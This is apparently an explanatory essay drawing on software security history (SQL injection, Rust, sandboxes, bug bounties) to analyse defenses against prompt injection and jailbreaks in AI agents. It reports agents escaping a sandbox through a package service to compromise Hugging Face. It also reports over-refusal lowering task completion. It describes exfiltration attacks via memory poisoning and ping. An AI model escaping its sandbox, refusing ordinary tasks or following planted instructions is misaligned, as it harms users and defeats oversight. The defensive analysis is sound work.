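`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every customer, and the database returns all their balances.

A programmer could try to neutralize quotation marks and other special characters in the typed text, which is known as escaping. OWASP strongly discourages relying on this, because the details differ between databases and nobody can guarantee that it stops every injection. It recommends a parameterized query, which has a placeholder where the name would go:

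`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The program gives the database this command first, then sends the typed text separately, as a value to compare with the names in the table. If someone types `tom' or '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with exactly that name and finds none. Nothing a customer types can change the command, because the programmer fixed its structure before the text arrived. The programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type or recognize an attack.

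A placeholder in a parameterized query can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so a program that lets users choose a table or column should pick its name from a fixed list. Parameterized queries also don't check whether a customer is entitled to the balance she asks for, so she could type someone else's name. This is one reason OWASP also recommends restricting what each database account can read.

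### Memory-safe languages

In a buffer overflow, input that is too long for its buffer overwrites neighboring memory, as in the Index Server flaw that Code Red exploited. C and C++, the languages behind much of Windows, Chrome and Android, leave it to the programmer to prevent this. They also allow use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. Chromium is the open-source browser underlying Chrome, and its developers' page *Memory safety* analyzes 912 serious security bugs since 2015. Around 70% were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs.

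Microsoft found almost the same share. In Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019), Gavin Thomas, a manager at the company's security response center, reported that memory errors caused about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed and assigned a CVE each year. Microsoft added that this share had hardly changed in over a decade, a period that covers most of the SDL's history. The SDL may still have reduced memory errors, since their share would stay steady if every kind of flaw fell equally, but training, code review and static analysis had clearly not eliminated them. Thomas argued that instead of giving developers more tools and training, Microsoft should give them a language in which they couldn't make these errors.

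Most programming languages are already memory-safe. They usually rely on a garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a running program no longer needs, but garbage collection is too slow for the core of an operating system. Rust, which began at Mozilla, avoids this slowdown by checking most of its memory rules before the program runs. If an input is too long for its buffer, an ordinary Rust program stops with an error instead of overwriting the memory next to the buffer.

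Google's Android team started moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. According to Google (2024), memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of memory errors fell too, so their share didn't drop only because people found more flaws of other kinds.

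This happened even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws in old code run out as people find and fix them. If λ is the average time a flaw survives, then after t years

flaws per line = flaws per line when new × e^(−t/λ)

If flaws have an average lifetime (λ) of 2.5 years, which is about what Google has seen in Android and Chrome, new code has roughly 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A broader study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which lower the ratio to 3.4. OpenBSD's old code also became safer with age. Google largely stopped adding new memory errors and relied on years of patching to reduce the old ones, so it avoided the enormous expense of rewriting Android.

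By late 2025, Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, a buffer overflow that it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The comparison somewhat favors Rust, since people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, and one flaw is a very small count. But even with five flaws, Rust's rate would be about a thousand times lower.

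Rust doesn't make memory errors impossible. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the language normally forbids, such as controlling hardware directly. The near-miss came from code of this kind. Reviewers can concentrate on these blocks, whereas in C++ a memory error could be almost anywhere. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, so rewriting FaceTime in Rust would not have stopped callers from listening in before anyone answered.

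Using Rust seems to have saved Google time as well. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. He compared changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom use both languages. They may still have used Rust for different kinds of work, so the language may not explain the whole difference. Even so, it is unusual for a security measure to save time. The SDL's reviews and security pushes, for example, took time away from building features.

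### The argument that prompt injection has no such fix

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks the success of parameterized queries may mislead developers who see prompt injection as the same problem. A database treats commands and values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. Developers can label some of the input as data or train the model to give instructions priority, but he sees these methods as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one.

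Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that SQL has a formal grammar, which lets a database separate commands from values, while English has nothing comparable. "Send the March invoice to Anna" is an instruction if the user types it to her email assistant, but the same words are only text to summarize if they appear in a stranger's email.

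David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be completely preventable. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only limit the harm a model does, for example by putting the security boundary outside the model. He says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

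Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and he also expects a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection if they don't design for prompt injection from the start. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. It took about a decade of break-ins and leaks before better defaults made it rare.

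*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* tries to turn the argument into a proof. Suppose that an observer sees one of a model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when each is equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.98, even the best guesser is wrong 1% of the time. For single tokens, overlap is certain, since a word like "the" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. For representations deeper inside the model, which also reflect the surrounding text and its labels, the paper assumes that there is overlap and doesn't prove it. That is the part that matters most, because the model decides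 what to do from these deeper representations.

At most, the paper rules out a guarantee that a model will never fail, so a model that fails once in a billion attempts would be consistent with it. The result also doesn't cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts, though widely used chat models don't work that way.

David C's premise has a similar gap. A model that only predicts the next token can still learn to make different predictions depending on whether a marker labels the preceding text as untrusted. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that well-written software can stop an attacker's text from breaking out of its label, although the text can still contain a convincing imitation of a trusted label. Developers can therefore enforce a boundary until the model reads its input. After that, they depend on the model having learned to respect that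 boundary.

### Training models to respect the boundary

Structured queries, one of several methods researchers have tried for teaching models this, are modeled on parameterized queries. The program around the model puts the developer's or user's instructions in one channel and outside text in another. As *ResumeShield* (2026) explains, special tokens reserved for the system's designer separate the two. Ordinary code does the separating, as in a database, but researchers rely on fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions only from the first channel.

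Preference training instead uses pairs of responses to an input that contains a planted instruction. One response ignores the instruction and does the user's task, while the other obeys the instruction. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Chen and colleagues applied a 2025 version of this method, Meta-SecAlign, to the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. On one benchmark, the success rate of a fixed set of injections fell from 98.9% to 2.9%.

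OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks more than two sources. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the source ranked i-th would accept. Starting with the highest-ranked source,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if any responses satisfy both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the developer wants answers in French, and the user asks for the PIN. Many French responses would satisfy the first two instructions, but none of them would reveal the PIN, so the model ignores the user's instruction and refuses in French.

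A model could learn to do well on such conflicts by refusing anything that mentions a PIN or password. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. They also chose tasks that a short computer program could grade, because a model that grades responses can be fooled. After the training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. But its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model dropped from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users would like its style also fell.

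Attackers who adapted to a particular defense have usually done much better than these benchmarks suggest. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defenses.

Chen and colleagues think they have found one reason Meta-SecAlign was among them. To keep the model useful, its training discouraged it from drifting too far from the original model's responses to the same input. But the original model tended to obey planted instructions, so the training was pulling in two directions. Their new method, SecPO, replaces the original model's response to the planted text with its response to a clean version of the input. The ideal is

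response to (task + planted instruction) = original model's response to (task alone)

The researchers can calculate the right-hand side because they planted the instructions and know the original input. They also trained the model on much stronger attacks than those used to train Meta-SecAlign. In a test of agents that use tools, an automated attacker had 800 attempts at each of 80 tasks. It succeeded on seven tasks (8.8%) against the new model and 63 (78.8%) against Meta-SecAlign. The new model averaged 89.1% on six tests of general ability, compared with 88.9% for the original model.

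This large improvement weakens the claim that training can't create a useful boundary. It still leaves seven of 80 tasks hijacked, where a correctly written parameterized query would leave none. The effect is closer to that of static analysis on buffer overflows than to that of Rust.

SecPO also solves an easier problem than the one many products face. It assumes that someone has correctly labeled every piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and it trains the model to ignore all instructions in untrusted text. But an email assistant sometimes has to act on an email, such as when a customer asks for an invoice and the user has told the assistant to handle such requests. Chen and colleagues say that getting a model to follow an outside instruction only when the user's request allows it remains an open problem. Many of the attacks that still worked exploited this ambiguity by presenting an unauthorized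 action as a necessary part of the user's task.

A model can also become too suspicious. On a benchmark of ordinary tasks that require an agent to adjust its plans as it reads new information, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0%, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to unnecessary refusals, and they don't consider prompt injection solved.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

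Separating instructions from data does little against jailbreaks, because a user who asks for help with a weapon is allowed to give the model instructions. Ranking the lab's rules above the user's requests helps more. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, their training cut GPT-5-Mini's unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7%. But the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a differently worded request may bring it out.

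A lab could instead remove the relevant text from the training data. The model might be just as easy to jailbreak, but the attacker would get a useless answer. This is the nearest equivalent to a memory-safe language, since it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea on biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and others on filtered versions. They first used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training data. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classed as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train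 the model.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related biology that is not itself harmful. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, and no worse on tests of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards for open-weight models usually failed within several hundred steps. This resistance is especially valuable for open-weight models, which a lab can't patch after release.

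Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, because the models could read and use facts they had never learned. Many current products can search the web, so their labs would also have to control what the search returns. Separate training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics helped with this problem. No defense they tried withstood the combination of further training and information supplied in the prompt.

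The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and not very knowledgeable. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the biology questions correctly, when guessing would get a quarter right. A far more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question. The limited evidence on model size is encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studied models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering reduced the unwanted abilities more in the larger ones. But even the largest was smaller than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so this is weak evidence about the systems that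 leading labs sell.

Filtering works best when few people have a legitimate need for the knowledge. Most chatbot users will never need detailed virology, but the dispute over Fable 5 was about finding flaws in software, which defenders and attackers do in much the same way. A model that had never read about buffer overflows would be little use to a criminal trying to exploit one or an engineer trying to fix one. *Open Technical Problems* says it is unclear whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive skills.

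Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use knowledge, but they consider it safer than relying on today's post-training safeguards. They also found that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently, while doing so would be quite expensive for an outsider. A lab could therefore train a filtered model for the public and restore the knowledge in a version for vetted specialists. By contrast, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only safeguards prevent Fable users from accessing Mythos's capabilities.

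## Limiting what a successful attack can do

Parameterized queries and Rust each prevent one class of flaw, but Microsoft had no such tool for every mistake its engineers could make. In the other half of its reform, which Lipner and Howard call "Secure by Default", designers therefore expected the finished product to contain flaws and set it up to minimize the harm an attacker could do by exploiting one. Microsoft's *How Do They Do It?* describes this approach as "a recognition that you never will" get the code right from the outset. The same assumption suits AI agents, since training has not made models immune to prompt injection.

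### Turning features off

An attacker can't exploit a service that isn't running. In *Attack Surface*, Howard told developers to turn off by default any feature that fewer than 80% of their customers use, and to make it easy to turn back on. Microsoft turned off more than 20 services in Windows Server 2003. Administrators who wanted the web server had to install it, and it served only static pages until they enabled more.

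In early 2004, Microsoft fixed a flaw in an old encryption protocol that few people still needed. The fix was critical for Windows 2000 web servers that used encryption, because they enabled the protocol by default. Windows Server 2003 contained the same flawed code but left the protocol off, so attackers could not exploit the flaw unless an administrator had turned the protocol on. Some of the drop in serious bulletins for Windows Server 2003 may therefore come from flaws that were still in the code but that attackers could not reach.

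Least privilege limits the damage when attackers get in. In June 2004 Microsoft warned of a flaw in Crystal Reports, another company's reporting software, that could let attackers read and delete files. Howard explains that Microsoft's web platform ran such software under an account with few privileges by default, so an attacker could read files but not delete them.

Windows used to start programs automatically from USB drives, a feature called Autorun, and malware spread that way. Autorun was working as designed, so there was no coding mistake for a patch to correct. In February 2011 Microsoft released an update that restricted Autorun on older versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May, infections per scanned computer had fallen 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Windows Vista compared with 2010. A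 before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but these are large drops for three months.

### Sandboxes and memory protections

A web browser has to open pages written by strangers, so it can't leave its riskiest feature off. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes a browser divided into two parts. The rendering engine interprets web pages, and the browser kernel handles files, passwords and the network. The engine runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks its direct access to the user's files. If a malicious page takes over the engine, the attacker still has to go through the kernel, which grants only certain requests. The kernel also avoids risky work. For example, it downloads a website's icon but leaves the decoding to the engine, because image decoders have a history of flaws.

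Barth and colleagues, who designed the sandbox, estimated its benefit by examining a year of vulnerabilities disclosed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari. Of the 54 that let an attacker run any code, the sandbox would have contained 38, or 70%. This figure is an estimate, not a count of attacks stopped. Even with the sandbox, an attacker who controlled the engine could still read the user's cookies for every website.

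Other protections make a memory error harder to exploit. Data execution prevention (DEP) stops the computer from running code in memory meant only for data, so an attacker can't simply send code through an unchecked buffer and have it run. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) changes where a program's parts sit in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where to find them. Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* (2010) presents both as ways to make exploits harder to develop, and acknowledges that attackers had already bypassed them in browsers. Chrome later added a protection against use-after-free bugs, and Google expected it to stop attackers from exploiting about half of those bugs (*Use-after-freedom*, 2022). Google was confident enough in this protection to rate the bugs it covers one severity level lower (*MiraclePtr*, 2024).

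It is harder to tell how many real attacks these measures prevented (Dumitraș, 2014, *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*). The number of serious flaws Microsoft patched rose from 121 in 2006 to 414 in 2015, while evidence that attackers were exploiting them declined, according to its Black Hat slides (*Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements*, 2016). Microsoft credits its mitigations for the decline, but faster patching could have contributed, and nobody can count exploits that stay secret. Still, Microsoft's Matt Miller said in a talk that worms like Nimda were no longer a regular occurrence (PortSwigger, *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*).

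### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

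Every part had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. He proposed capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant access to it. Users would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

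An email assistant has the user's authority over her mailbox, but it also reads text from anyone who writes to her. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use. He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't read the user's mailbox or send mail from her account, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

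An assistant built on a single model would be nearly useless under this rule, because it would lose its powers as soon as it opened a stranger's message. Researchers have therefore divided the work among several parts.

### Protecting the email assistant

Suppose a user asks her assistant to find the March invoice in her mail and send it to Anna. A stranger has sent her an email that mentions a March invoice and contains instructions for the assistant to send him her bank statements. If a single model both reads the mail and controls the tools, it may follow those instructions.

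Planning before reading removes the attacker's influence over which steps the assistant takes. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program:

```
emails  = search_mailbox("March invoice")
invoice = reader("copy out the invoice", emails)
send_email(to = contacts("Anna"), body = invoice)
```

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this "code-then-execute" in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The model writes the program before anything opens the stranger's email, so his text can't add a step that searches for bank statements. It also can't change the recipient, because Anna's address comes from the user's contacts.

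The reader in the program's second line is a separate model with no tools. The planning model never sees the reader's answer, which could expose it to the same planted text. The planning model refers to the answer only by the name `invoice`, and ordinary code fills in the contents when sending the email. Willison proposed this "dual LLM" arrangement in 2023.

The stranger can still fool the reader. If the search also returned a confidential contract, his text might make the reader copy that into the message, or add a request for Anna to pay a false bill. To catch this, the system has to track where each piece of data came from and who may see it. It attaches a label to every email, and anything the reader produces from several emails inherits all their restrictions:

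people who may see the output = people who may see email 1 ∩ people who may see email 2 ∩ …

Ordinary code checks the label just before the message is sent. If Anna isn't allowed to see the text, the code blocks the message or asks the user. The planted text can change what the reader writes, but not the label or the rule. A rule requiring approval before sending text derived from strangers' emails would also catch the false bill.

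CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines these steps. The planning model writes a program, and a special interpreter runs it, tracks the labels and checks them whenever the program uses a tool. In the invoice example, the user would probably have to confirm a legitimate request, because the accountant who sent the invoice hadn't addressed it to Anna.

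Such interruptions become more frequent when a model reads many sources together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, explains that nobody can yet trace which inputs influenced which part of a model's output, so the system has to give the whole output the labels of every input. If the model reads 20 people's emails, the user may be the only person allowed to see the result.

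CaMeL also doesn't prevent some attacks. It doesn't try to stop planted text from making a summary false, the third threat listed for the email assistant. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two ways to leak information indirectly. For example, an attacker may learn something about a private value from whether the program stops with an error.

### What the protection costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model from 2025, completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

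Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test of a different system, Progent. In Progent, a language model writes rules for the task, and ordinary code enforces them each time a tool is used. The researchers ran it on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks in each of three simulated applications, including a workspace with a calendar and email.

| Application | Attacks that succeeded, without Progent | With Progent | Tasks completed under attack, without Progent | With Progent |
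|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent stopped most of the banking attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. In the workspace application, it halved the agent's usefulness and prevented no attacks, because the undefended model had already ignored every planted instruction. The protected agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. But Qwen2.5-7B both wrote the rules and did the tasks, and a stronger model might write rules that block fewer legitimate actions.

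The researchers then tried an attack designed for Progent that presented the malicious action as a step the user had already approved. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though they caution that the gentler wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey. Their company, LaunchSafe, bases its own security tools on this approach. Most published results for similar systems come from fixed sets of attacks, and defenses that rely on the model's judgment once looked strong on such tests too.

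There is still good reason to expect ordinary code to hold up better than a model against a persistent attacker, because a correct rule about who may receive an email gives the same result on the hundredth attempt as on the first. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some tasks resisted repeated attacks.

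### What companies recommend and ship

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise it, or there has to be some other reliable check. An email assistant naturally has all three, and Meta suggests three ways to remove one. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless the user has checked the draft.

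Limiting whom the assistant can email stops it from forwarding bank statements to a stranger, but not from sending fraudulent messages to the user's contacts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating mail to colleagues as safe, because an attacker could have the assistant ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive request. They recommend that the user confirm these messages too. Confirmation is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant, and even a careful user can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

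In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the assistant may open web addresses that come from trusted sources but not ones it composes itself, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack of this kind on ChatGPT's Mac app. Planted text got into the app's memory feature, and the app then leaked the user's later conversations through the address of an invisible image.

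Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox. An earlier weakness shows how complete the rules must be. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran ping, a network command, without asking. An attacker could plant an instruction that made Claude Code use ping to leak a developer's secret keys.

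OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends that untrusted text alone never authorize a consequential action. In one example, which involves no attacker, an agent processing invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. Company policy allows both the vendor and the amount, but nobody has authorized a new contract. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting an agent's authority to its current task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. It accepts a second model as a reviewer, but not as the only protection against an action that must never happen automatically. Google's three principles for agents, published in 2025, also call for limited powers.

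### Whether useful agents can work with less access

One objection is that people want agents because agents can read everything and act on it. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks her assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to her calendar. Here a stranger's text has to affect what the assistant does.

A careful design can handle this case by letting the reader return only a yes or no, a date and a time, and having ordinary code reject anything else. The worst a stranger could do is add a false meeting, which he could also do by sending a false invitation. But if the user tells the assistant to do whatever her accountant asks by email, no fixed format will cover everything the reader might need to return. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem in this area, because nobody has worked out in general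 which of them can be made secure.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about email, because they think the choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text. But their own example of replying with whatever information a sender requests is difficult, because the sender chooses what the assistant searches for even if the plan is always to read, search and reply. They doubt that developers can offer reliable guarantees for general-purpose agents with current models, and they recommend building agents that are more specialized.

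Software makers also faced the objection that security restrictions get in the way of legitimate use. Turning on the firewall in Windows XP would have stopped families from sharing files and a printer at home, so Microsoft left those connections open to computers on the same local network. Barth and colleagues rejected stricter research designs that isolated websites from one another because those designs broke existing sites. Chromium's weaker sandbox passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and millions of people used it. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can drive employees to less controlled tools.

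These precedents suggest fitting the restrictions to the work. An agent may need very broad access over a year but little of it for any one task, so a developer can grant permissions task by task. But translating a plain English request into exact permissions is difficult. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that current systems usually leave this to a language model, with no guarantee that the resulting rules match what the user meant.

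In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on internal evaluations got past their sandbox's restrictions, compromised the AI platform Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections, but the agents could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make internet requests on their behalf. The service was a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler. The incident shows how easily designers overlook an indirect route, but it doesn't prove some critics' view that capable agents will break out of any restrictions. Some of the models' own safeguards, which would normally have supported the sandbox, were off at the time.

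### Why this helps less with jailbreaks

These designs do little against a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user the designs are meant to protect. Narisetty and colleagues distinguish content failures, in which a chatbot says something harmful, from authorization failures, in which an agent does something harmful. The systems they study address only authorization failures.

If a user persuades the email assistant to explain how to make a weapon, CaMeL's checks would find nothing to block, because the plan uses no tools and only the user receives the output. Limiting the model's privileges to the user's own wouldn't help either, because she needs only a reply.

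Restricting an agent's tools helps somewhat if an attacker wants the agent itself to act, for example by breaking into a company's network, because a lab that runs the agent can limit which computers it connects to. But if the model writes a working exploit, the attacker can copy it and run it on her own machine.

The closest equivalent to least privilege is to limit who can use a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. This works even if the model is easy to jailbreak, provided the lab chooses its partners well and nobody else gets access. But it also excludes the many defenders who, as Moussouris complained, would never qualify.

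## Bug bounties: paying outsiders to report flaws

A company can limit the damage from a flaw it doesn't know about, but it can't fix the flaw until it learns of it. Outsiders often notice a flaw first, as Grant Thompson did with FaceTime. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay them for reporting flaws. Large software companies took almost two decades to accept the idea. AI labs now run bounties too, but they pay more readily for prompt injection than for jailbreaks.

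### How bounties spread

In 1995 Netscape offered cash and merchandise to people who reported security flaws in a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* says the idea took off only nine years later, when Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, began paying $500 for reports of critical flaws. Google followed in 2010 with $1,337 for a flaw in its Chrome browser.

Facebook's hired testers missed many flaws that outsiders later reported through its bounty program. The company had paid professionals to attack its site every week for a year, and the 52 tests found about 80 vulnerabilities. Alex Rice, who worked on security there, felt confident enough to open the program on a Friday. By Monday morning, he told Fisher (2021) in *Uprising in the Valley*, Facebook had some 300 confirmed vulnerabilities. Some people may have known for months about the flaws they reported,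 so the weekend's total probably overstates how fast outsiders can find new ones.

Microsoft resisted for longer. In 2008 one of its executives said publicly that the company would never pay for vulnerability information while he worked there. Katie Moussouris, who later created its program, writes in Luta Security's *Celebrating 10 Years of Microsoft's Bug Bounties* (2023) that the main reason was that researchers were already sending in flaws for free. She had calculated that paying $5,000 for every flaw in Windows, Office and Internet Explorer, including older versions, would cost less than $1.9 million. Microsoft spent more than that creating and testing a single emergency patch, but $1.9 million still looked expensive compared with getting the reports for free.

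Brokers weakened this argument. Companies such as the Zero Day Initiative bought flaws from researchers and passed them to Microsoft for free, but published the details after 120 days. Microsoft's leaders agreed to pay researchers once brokers were reporting more flaws than researchers reported directly. Moussouris needed at least two years of data to prove the trend, and brokers eventually did report more Internet Explorer flaws than researchers reported directly.

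In June 2013 Microsoft offered bounties for flaws in test versions of Windows 8.1 and Internet Explorer 11. In the browser's first 30 days of testing, the company received 18 reports of medium- or high-severity flaws, four of which let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. It paid less than $28,000 for them. Most customers didn't have the new browser yet, so Microsoft could fix these flaws without waiting for anyone to install a patch. In this respect, a bounty on a test version is closer to designed-in security than to patching.

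By 2023 Microsoft had paid researchers more than $60 million in bug bounties. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025.

### How a program works

A company has to set its bounty program's scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot AI assistants, under terms last revised in November 2024, covers flaws that the company rates critical or important but excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Limiting the scope also keeps costs down. When Moussouris planned Microsoft's first bounties, she left out a common kind of Windows flaw that gives someone already using a computer more control over it, because paying for such flaws "would bankrupt us".

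Researchers have to prove a flaw to be paid for it. Microsoft asks for steps that its engineers can repeat on the latest version, and it pays more for clear reports. A critical flaw in Copilot earns $30,000 with a high-quality report but $12,000 with a poor one.

When several people report the same flaw, Microsoft pays the first and may also pay a later reporter who adds new information. Without such a rule, a group of friends could sell the same flaw many times. The rule is hard on researchers, who may spend weeks on a flaw and then learn that someone else reported it the day before.

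Deciding how much to pay is harder than it sounds. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, collected data on programs hosted by HackerOne in late 2018 and early 2019. Companies paid an average of $7,924 for a critical flaw and $225 for a minor one, but a program's average bounty explained only about 5% of the variation in how many reports it received. Money may still matter, since a company with a well-defended product may have to pay more because its flaws are rare.

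Researchers also need legal protection. Dino Dai Zovi, a security researcher, told Fisher that some companies had sued people who reported flaws to them. A bounty changes the legal position because the company has invited the report. Microsoft publishes a safe harbor policy, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Researchers testing Copilot must use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone and stop once they have demonstrated the flaw.

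### What Chrome and Firefox got for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) is the best-known study of whether bounties are worth the cost. It covers about three years of bounties for two browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
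| Share of patched vulnerabilities that came from the program | 28% | 24% |

SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that Chrome's program cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while one engineer on a browser security team would cost about $500. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive internal researcher found 263 flaws.

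The comparison somewhat overstates the value of bounties. Mozilla paid a fixed $3,000 per flaw, and 190 bounties at that price come to $570,000, so the total leaves out the time staff spent checking reports, including the worthless ones. Some researchers would also have reported the flaws they found for nothing, as they did at Microsoft. Even so, finding a quarter of a browser's patched flaws for roughly the cost of one engineer is good value, and would remain so unless the review time was very large.

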